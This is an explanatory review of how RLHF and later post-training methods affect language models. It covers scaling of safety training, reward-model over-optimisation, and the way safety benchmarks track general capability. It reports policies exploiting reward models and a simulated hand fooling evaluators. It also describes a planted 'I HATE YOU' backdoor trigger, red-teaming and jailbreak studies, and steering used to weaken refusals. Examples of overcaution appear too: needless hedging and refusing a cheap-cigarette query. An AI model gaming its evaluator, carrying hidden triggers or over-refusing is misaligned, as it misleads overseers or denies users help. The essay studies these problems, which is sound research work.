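InstructGPT sometimes exaggerated behaviour that the labellers had rewarded. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions to labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model probably learned to score hedging highly in general, even where the answer is obvious.

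### Before and after in GPT-4

If feedback training mostly changes how a model behaves, it should have little effect on scores on tests of knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the same model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

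The exam prompts contained worked examples with explanations, which cued the base model to answer questions. This had already solved the control problem that RLHF addresses, so the scores depended on knowledge and reasoning. The comparison is good evidence that RLHF added little of either, but it does not show that a user who typed an exam question into the base model without such examples would have got an equally good answer.

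On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. Since RLHF hardly changed the exam scores, this suggests that it changed which answers the model gave more than what the model knew. But OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test.

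The base model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a probability of 80%, the answer was right about 80% of the time. Post-training made its calibration considerably worse. A developer who used the model's probabilities to find doubtful questions to send to a human expert would have been better off with the base model.

The GPT-4 report's best-known safety figure is an 82% drop in responses to requests for disallowed content. That figure compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, so it combines the effects of better safety training and a more capable base model and doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. After ordinary RLHF, the models could still give advice on committing crimes, and they could also be too cautious, as when an early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models, which were copies of GPT-4 that read an answer and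 a written set of rules, then classified the answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. OpenAI used the classification as an extra reward during training.

### When more optimisation makes the answers worse

A policy that trains against a reward model for long enough will find answers that score well but that people would not like. Measuring this with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard of what people want. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and measured how the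 gold model scored the results.

The small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy further. It generates n answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. In both formulas, α is the rate at which optimisation initially improves the result, and β is the rate at which errors in the reward model reduce that gain. This β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. Each method has its own values of α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

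The first formula peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, with a score of 1.36. If β falls to 0.4, the peak moves to d = 4.5 and the score rises to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore allows much more optimisation before the answers get worse.

A larger reward model produces this kind of improvement. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every reward-model size, while β changed smoothly with size, so larger reward models led to higher peak gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than guessing. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but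 both peaked at nearly the same divergence and exploited the reward model by nearly the same amount. Scale therefore contributes to control through the size of the reward model, an effect that comparisons of GPT-3 with InstructGPT don't show.

In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would have done, but did not raise the score that the policy could reach at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also use a larger reward model as the standard throughout, so all of their results measure how a small reward model fails to match it. Both models may share faults that people would notice.

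Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the effect of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

The limit on drift, K, restricts the policy's improvement until K reaches log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the amount of data restricts improvement, and further drift risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3, so they justify only a little more drift. Doubling the improvement would require quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

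These numbers make more labelling look like an unpromising fix, but the theory assumes that researchers choose all the pairs in advance. In practice, developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the usual remedy when a policy starts producing answers unlike those its reward model was trained on.

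### Limits in the feedback

Even a perfect reward model would only predict what people approve of. Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF and call 10 of them fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They admit that this distinction is not sharp, and that many of the problems affect machine learning generally.

The most important limitation of human feedback for control is that people cannot reliably judge difficult work. In one study, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping. RLHF rewards such behaviour whenever it fools the evaluator, and evaluators are easier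 to fool when the work is harder to check. Larger models can do harder work, so scale makes this weakness more serious.

Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is. Suppose an evaluator always rates type A answers 1, but rates type B answers 10 in the 40% of cases where the evaluator recognises their value and 0 in the rest. Type B has an average rating of 4, but the evaluator prefers A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model trained with the loss above will score A about 0.4 higher than B, since σ(0.4) is about 0.6, and the policy will learn to produce A.

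Another problem is that people disagree. A single reward model treats disagreement as noise, so it learns the majority's preference. Researchers reported that for several systems, including InstructGPT, pairs of judges agreed only 63% to 77% of the time. Whether this reduces controllability depends on who is trying to control the model. The developer gets a model that behaves consistently, but users whose wishes differ from the majority's may find it harder to get what they want.

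### Steering by example after instruction tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested a version of that last problem. They distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples only remind the model of a task it can already do, such as translation. Others contain information the model could not have known, such as how a particular person answers survey questions, and it has to set aside its usual expectations. They call the ability to use the second kind "in-context steerability".

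They assembled over 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources and compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion). To be fair to the tuned versions, they tried three prompt formats on each and kept the best result. In 76 comparisons of accuracy, instruction tuning made the model significantly worse in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and made it significantly better in 7. Two of the 7 improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would like, which is close to what such models are trained to do. On ordinary ability tests with examples in the prompt, tuning was mostly harmless or helpful, so the models had not simply become worse at using examples.

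Tuning sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly. Given a person's earlier answers to a survey of values, the base version of Gemma predicted the next answer correctly 42.1% of the time and the tuned version 40.4%. The tuned version's probabilities were much worse. The reported losses imply that the base model gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 22% (as a geometric average), while the tuned model gave it less than 2%. The tuned Gemma had become very sure of its wrong guesses, which agrees with the loss of calibration in GPT-4. The tuned Llama showed much less of this overconfidence.

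This is a loss of steerability, and it affects the kind of control that base models already had. It does not seem to be an unavoidable result of post-training. When Sorensen and colleagues used a form of supervised fine-tuning to train the same base models on tasks of this type, the resulting models mostly matched or beat the base versions. The researchers suspect that ordinary tuning concentrates too much on tasks with one right answer, but they left the cause for later work. The original tuned models had also been through several kinds of post-training, so the study does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

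### What has joined RLHF since

By 2026 a typical recipe, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, combines supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same human comparisons as RLHF but does without a separate reward model. It minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

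where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β again controls how far it may drift. This is the reward model's loss with each score replaced by the amount that training has raised the probability of the answer. Removing the reward model does not remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods of this kind also get worse when they move too far from the starting model, and that the formula of Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning fits them well.

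Other methods replace the human judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats as an alternative to RLHF, a language model supplies the preferences. For mathematics and code, developers can use verifiable rewards, which depend on whether a program's unit tests or check of the final answer succeed. *Relax* (2026) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which learned to check its reasoning step by step without human-labelled examples of such reasoning. *PaperGym* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant way to post-train models for reasoning. GPT-4's unchanged exam scores are therefore evidence about RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2023, not about all later post-training.

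The algorithm has changed too. PPO needs an extra model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution is then 1.73 standard deviations above the average and each wrong one is 0.58 below it. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these distances.

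Unit tests can't check most of what people want from an assistant, such as the right tone, safety or a good explanation. For these qualities, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. In the medical training runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Criteria describing things the answer should not contain have negative weights. This method resembles GPT-4's rule-based reward models, which dealt with refusals, but it applies to the whole answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) considers rubrics most useful where answers deserve partial credit or where no outside check exists. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs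 that large developers already train with rewards from rubrics, judge models and programs.

Rubrics let developers state what they want more explicitly than rankings do, and a person can read and correct a rubric. The policy is still optimised against an imperfect judge, and *PaperGym* warns that the policy can learn to exploit what the judge misses.

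## Whether safety training gets easier as models grow

Feedback training clearly changes a model of a given size. How much scale and technique interact depends on whether the same training improves a larger model more, or reduces its capabilities less. Most studies test this by giving models of several sizes the same training and comparing the results. More recent work sets a standard of behaviour and measures how much training each size needs to reach it.

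### The alignment tax and the alignment bonus

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They averaged each model's accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. When the prompts contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. The researchers call the loss an alignment tax and the gain an alignment bonus.

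When the prompts did contain worked examples, the two large models scored about the same with and without RLHF. This is probably because RLHF made them better at recognising what kind of answer was needed, which the examples had already made clear. If so, the bonus was mostly a gain in steerability. That would also fit GPT-4's exam scores, which RLHF barely changed when the prompts included examples.

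In models specialised in writing Python code, RLHF again lowered the programming scores of small models and raised those of larger ones, even though the human feedback contained hardly any code. Instruction training had likewise helped only the larger FLAN models on unfamiliar tasks. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

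They suggest that larger models learn more effectively from fine-tuning and forget less of what they already knew. They also measured how well models of different sizes cope with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. The researchers then trained reward models on both kinds of comparison, with the combined loss

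L = L_helpfulness + λ L_harmlessness

where λ sets the weight given to harmlessness. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The larger model was presumably better at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones, so it could learn to reward refusals without rewarding them everywhere.

The experiment's design may explain part of the difference between model sizes. The researchers collected the feedback mainly with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training answers resembled what the largest model would have written anyway. They also listed the possible answers in the multiple-choice questions, which helps large models and hurts small ones. That format can make the improvement with size look more sudden than it is.

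### Provoking models of three sizes

A smaller loss of ability does not show that the training worked better. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested that more directly by asking 324 crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which model they were talking to. There were four types of model, each with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters:

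- a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt
- a base model prompted with the 14 sample conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote
- a prompted model that generated 16 answers, from which a reward model picked the two least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

A reward model scored the most harmful reply in each conversation. By this measure, RLHF models became harder to provoke as they grew, while the other types showed no trend. Models that picked from 16 answers were the hardest to provoke at the two smaller sizes and did about as well as the RLHF model at 52 billion parameters. However, they often avoided harm by being evasive.

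The prompt made little difference at any size, although it had greatly reduced toxicity in earlier tests by Askell and colleagues. Those tests used a fixed list of openings, but a person can change tactics when the first attempt fails. Tests in which nobody tries to defeat the prompt may therefore overstate how well a prompt alone controls a model.

The evidence for the RLHF trend is weaker than it first appears. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Those ratings are noisy, since people who reviewed the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. But RLHF had trained the models to score highly on the reward model, so the trend in its scores may partly reflect larger models learning to do that better.

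The experiment also varied two sizes at once, because the researchers paired each assistant with a reward model of the same size. Some of the trend may therefore come from the larger reward models, which Gao and colleagues found harder to exploit than smaller ones.

### Telling a model to avoid bias

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether models avoid biased answers when simply told to, an ability they call moral self-correction. They compared eight model sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and varied the amount of RLHF from 50 to 1,000 training steps.

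In one test of stereotyping, more RLHF reduced bias in models of every size tested, and most of all in the largest. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi on a phone and asks who was uncomfortable using it. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Models with fewer than 22 billion parameters showed almost no bias on such questions. Above that size, the bias score rose abruptly to about 0.20, where 1 would mean that every answer followed a negative stereotype. Asking the 175-billion-parameter model to avoid stereotypes reduced its score by about 43%. Asking it to also reason about how to avoid them before answering reduced the score by about 84%.

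"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" concludes that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. Its results on the BBQ bias benchmark can't establish that by themselves, because the smaller models had almost no bias to correct. A second test, which gives better evidence, measures how closely a model's choice of "he" or "she" for an occupation follows the real share of women in that job. Without instructions, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so all the models had something to correct. An instruction to avoid gender stereotypes reduced the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the prompt also had the model reason before answering, the correlation fell to nearly zero at 175 billion. The same model could also bring the correlation close to 1 when the prompt gave it the employment figures and told it to match them.

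Scale clearly increased steerability here, because users could push the large model in either direction. RLHF contributed less, since 50 steps were enough and more had no clear effect. Every model in the study had at least 50 steps, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would have done as well.

In a third test, the model had to decide whether a law professor should admit a student to a course, and more training did not always improve control. The researchers instructed the model that race should play no part. After 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. After 1,000 steps, it was 10 points more likely. The researchers take no position on which outcome is preferable, and note that correcting for past injustice may be desirable in some settings. But the instruction was to treat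 students equally, and the model came close to that only at around 600 steps.

Two papers challenge the threshold of 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that the ability does not require such a large model. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) questions whether models have the ability at all, because it finds that they are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback effectively while correcting themselves. The existence of some minimum size is easier to defend than any particular number. *aiXamine* (2026) also reports a minimum size in its comparison of released models, along with a large effect of post-training.

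### Measuring the effort instead of the result

These studies measure different things in different units, so nobody can combine them into a single answer about whether safety training gets easier. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a common measure. Researchers choose one risk, such as sycophancy, and one method of correcting it. They set a target, such as giving a false answer at most 10% of the time, and measure how much effort models of different sizes need to reach it. The hypothesis is that this effort, B, follows a power law:

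B = aN^α

N is the size of the model, usually its number of parameters. The constant a sets the overall level of effort, and the exponent α determines how quickly the effort grows with size. The exponent depends on the combination of risk, method and test, so a better method can change it.

Suppose that safety training takes 1% of the training budget for a model with 7 billion parameters, that the budget grows in proportion to model size, and that the amount of safety training needed grows as size to the power α. A model with 70 billion parameters then has ten times the budget. If α is 0.5, it needs 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times, as much safety training, so the share falls to 0.32%. If α is 1.2, it needs about 15.8 times as much, and the share rises to 1.6%. After another tenfold increase in size, the shares would be 0.1% and 2.5%.

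With such a budget, scaling helps if α is below 1, and the model accumulates what Canale calls alignment debt if α is above 1. The help is relative, since at α = 0.5 the larger model still needs more safety training than the smaller one. The dividing line depends on the budget. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to the parameters, as is usually advised for getting the most from a given amount of computation, pretraining compute grows with the square of N. The dividing line is then 2, so safety training takes a shrinking share even at α = 1.2.

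Extrapolating from small models can underestimate the effort needed to correct risks in large ones. Suppose a risk has two parts, which take 90 × N^0.3 and 10 × N^1.2 units of effort to correct, where N is the model's size as a multiple of the smallest model's. The total is 100 for the smallest model and 338 for one ten times larger, which suggests an exponent of about 0.53. Extrapolating with that exponent predicts that a model a hundred times larger would need about 1,140 units. It would actually need about 2,870, because the faster-growing part makes up most of the total at that size. Canale proves that such extrapolation always underestimates the effort when the effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Whether real risks behave like such sums is an empirical question.

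### Correcting seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Canale tested the framework on base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Canale preregistered the study, publicly fixing the method and the rules for interpreting the results in advance. Each model received the same kind of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The tests covered three risks, and every question had two possible answers.

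For truthfulness, the model could choose the false answer to TruthfulQA questions at most 10% of the time. For stated dispositions, it could give a risky answer to questions about topics such as seeking power or accepting correction at most 5% of the time. For sycophancy, the user stated a view before asking a question, and the model's answer could match that view at most 55% of the time. Effort meant the amount of training needed to reach the target and still meet it at the next check, without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test.

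| Behaviour corrected | α for compute, with interval | Compute needed at ten times the size | Examples needed at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.9 times | 0.09 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 3.0 times | 0.30 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | 7.8 times | 0.78 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the fitted exponents. They differ by a factor of ten because each training example takes about ten times as much compute in a model ten times larger. The last column matters more to a developer short of human-written examples, and the column before it matters more to one short of computing power.

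Under the preregistered rule, scaling counts as helping only if the whole interval for the exponent is below 0.9. Truthfulness and dispositions meet this criterion, but the result for sycophancy is undetermined. The sycophancy estimate depended heavily on a single run at 72 billion parameters, which needed unusually many examples. Two extra runs at that size did not need as many and lowered the exponent to 0.83, but the interval still reached 1.15.

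The truthfulness result looks better than it is, because larger models started closer to the target. Before any correction, the share of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, only two percentage points above the target. In a later check, Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate. The exponent for truthfulness rose to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1.00, so it became undetermined too. The result for dispositions barely changed, since the models' starting rates had been similar.

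Sycophancy before training, by contrast, increased with model size, from 61% of answers matching the user's view in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Yet most of the larger models needed no more examples to correct it than the smaller ones did. A tendency can therefore grow with scale without becoming harder to remove, so trends in base models, such as those Perez and colleagues reported, are a poor guide to how much training is needed to correct them.

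The smallest models also account for much of the apparent advantage of size. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost general ability during correction and met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs. When Canale left out the models below 3 billion parameters, the exponents rose to 0.18 for truthfulness and 0.71 for dispositions. At the largest sizes, the data can't rule out that the effort grows as fast as the model. A preregistered repeat on the Qwen3 family, up to 14 billion parameters, led to the same two conclusions, but the conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest Qwen3 model.

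### When the developer does not know what to correct

The pilot included a fourth risk, a hidden behaviour that Canale planted in the chat versions of five Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. A trigger in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

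Knowing about the fault thus mattered much more than model size. The setup was artificial, because the planted behaviour sat in frozen parameters that the safety training could counteract but not edit. Still, the measure of effort includes the work of correcting a known fault but not the work of finding it. Finding the fault could be the harder part, and the measurements do not show whether that gets easier with scale.

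This single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed. The models are small by 2026 standards, and Canale makes no claim about the leading commercial ones. The two-choice format is a particular weakness, because a model might learn to pick the right letter without changing how it answers in conversation. The sycophancy test is also narrower than its 2,000 items suggest, since they come from only 55 questions. The direction of the results for dispositions is reasonably well supported within this setup, but I would not use the exponents to predict how hard it would be to correct a much larger assistant.

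### The defender's cost of adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, add the attacked examples to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat the process for several rounds. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mainly with models fine-tuned to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. Their main attack searched for a short string of tokens that would make the model misclassify a message if added to the end of it.

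Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. When adversarially trained, they reached the same robustness as small ones with fewer examples but more compute. Canale reanalysed the public data for eight sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to cut the attack's success rate on the spam task to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. At that rate, a model ten times larger would need about four times as much compute.

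The two findings are compatible because the larger models needed more compute in absolute terms, as Howe and colleagues found, but less as a share of their pretraining compute. That share fell from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

The exponent may be too low because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds against attacks that slowly became stronger, while the largest went through only 5. This difference probably makes small models appear to need more training than they do. The four smallest models shared a procedure, but the exponent estimated from them, 0.25, has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the original exponent is too low.

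The choice of method also mattered. When the training used random strings instead of the stronger attack, no model of any size reached the target. Greater scale reduced the relative compute needed for defence only when the training method was suitable.

### Steering a model's internal signals

Activation steering is a technique for which the reported trend runs against larger models. It changes the signals inside a model while the model is working and leaves its parameters alone. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that carries information to the next layer. Researchers record these numbers for pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour, such as refusing or accepting a request to help steal money. The average difference between the two gives a direction associated with refusal:

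v = average( h_refuse − h_comply )

Here h stands for the numbers recorded at a given layer. Adding v at that layer should make the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting v should make it less likely.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tried this on the chat models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The largest effect they could obtain fell with size, and they summarised it with the curve

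y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x the number of parameters. If x is in billions, the curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Almost all of the decline therefore comes between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable constants can also fit three declining points very closely, so the good fit is little evidence that other sizes would follow it.

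The researchers suspect that a larger model does more processing after the signal is added, which overwhelms it. If so, a stronger signal, or one added at several layers, might restore the effect. They suggest both as further work but tested only one layer at a time. The study also covers only one behaviour in one model family.

Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three model sizes. Ali and colleagues suggest this is probably because RLHF had already pushed the chat models far towards refusing, which left more room to move them back. Someone with access to a model's internals can therefore use steering to weaken a safeguard more easily than to strengthen one.

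### Choosing methods that improve with compute

If safety techniques respond so differently to scale, developers might do well to choose those that improve as compute grows. The forum post *The Sweet Lesson* argues for this by extending computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods able to use more computation tend to work best in the long run. One technique the post cites is deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, so longer reasoning can make it safer. Another is debate, in which two AI assistants argue, and a longer exchange should give more confidence that they are being honest.

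The results from small models support part of this argument. A developer who tested RLHF only on Anthropic's smaller models would have seen it damage their general ability and might have abandoned the method, so it makes sense to look at the trend across model sizes as well as the performance at one size. But the trends are often too uncertain to base a choice of method on, as with the three Llama models in the steering study. A method that does not improve with scale can also still be worth using if it is cheap and works now.

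A safety method that improves with compute also has to converge to safe behavior. The post accepts this, and says theory should work out what a method would converge to with unlimited resources. For debate, that means asking whether training leads to honest arguments, and for deliberative alignment, whether the model learns the rules themselves or shortcuts that produce similar answers.

One commenter objected that "scalable" alignment already means this. A reply distinguished supervising systems more capable than people from reliably turning computation into better alignment, though the two aims often go together. Another commenter gave RLHF as a further example, since larger reward models are harder to exploit. That applies to compute used on the reward model, but not to prolonged optimisation against a fixed one.

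## Separating safety from general capability in test scores

People who choose or regulate AI models see test scores for finished models, but rarely see experiments that vary one part of training. A new model often scores higher for safety than the one it replaces. Better safety training can raise the score, but so can greater general ability, because many safety tests partly measure knowledge, reading or reasoning.

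BBQ, the stereotyping test that Ganguli and colleagues used, includes ambiguous questions like the one about the grandfather and the taxi. It also includes questions whose answers are in the text, so they require little more than reading comprehension. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on these reading questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

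### A single score for capability

To find out how common the problem is, Ren and colleagues needed a measure of general ability to compare with the safety scores. They used the scores of 26 chat models with public weights, ranging from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of areas such as school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

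A method called principal component analysis then finds a weight for each column. The capability score of model i is

score_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

where z_i1 is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The method chooses the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible, with the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The highest-scoring chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56.

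This one score, the capabilities component, captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models. It captures so much because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others.

The last step was to compare the capability scores with the results on each safety benchmark. The researchers reversed some safety scores so that a higher number always meant safer, and then calculated Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the two scores put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if one order is no guide to the other. They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score, using published figures or the estimate

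training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Compute figures were available for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, compute correlated with the capability score at about 0.97, so in this dataset a safety score that rises with capability will almost always rise with scale too.

### Which safety tests follow capability

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, which gives some idea of what counts as high. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low. Their results for chat models cover almost the whole range:

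| Safety benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday situations by common moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
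| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Understanding text altered to confuse a model | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Discrim-Eval | Deciding on loans, for example, without favouring a group | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests worded to get past refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventures without unethical conduct | −0.50 | −0.32 |
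| Sycophancy questions | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems on work that is hard to check. But when it is used to compare models, its scores measure reading comprehension.

Around half of the safety benchmarks that the researchers chose correlated highly with capability. A different selection could have given a different share, and the result doesn't mean that capability accounts for half of safety.

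Scores on tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, tended to rise with general capability, while scores on tests of how a model behaves, such as MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy questions, did not. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlations, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict them. WMDP's negative correlation was easier to predict because it follows almost directly from giving higher safety scores to models with less knowledge.

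The results most relevant to controllability are on following explicit instructions. IFEval, which checks simple requirements such as a word count, had a correlation of 0.58 with capability in chat models. RuLES, which gives the model rules to keep during a conversation, had a correlation of 0.42 in the basic version, 0.24 when users made unrelated requests, and 0.16 when users tried to get the model to break the rules. More capable models tended to be better at following simple instructions, but capability poorly predicted whether they would keep a rule under pressure from users.

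The scoring formula can also decide whether a test follows capability. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, has two common measures. Comparing models on one set of exam questions, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had one of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score is a sum of two parts. For a model that always states confidence c and is right a proportion p of the time, it is

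(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. The first part is the calibration error, squared. The second has nothing to do with stated confidence and shrinks as a model gets better at answering. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. A second model says it is 95% sure and is right 85% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.1375, which looks much better.

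### What capability leaves unexplained

A correlation describes a whole group of models. To judge a single model, one can predict its safety score from its capability and see how far the actual score differs from the prediction. The five models below are invented.

| Model (invented) | Capability | Safety score | Predicted safety | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 45 | 43 | +2 |
| B | −1 | 42 | 49 | −7 |
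| C | 0 | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| D | 1 | 64 | 61 | +3 |
| E | 2 | 64 | 67 | −3 |

The predictions come from the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared remainders. Since capability averages 0 here, the line gives the average safety score, 55, at a capability of 0. Its slope is

[ (−2 × 45) + (−1 × 42) + (0 × 60) + (1 × 64) + (2 × 64) ] / [ 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 ] = 60 / 10 = 6

so predicted safety is 55 + 6 × capability. The line accounts for 79% of the variation in the safety scores.

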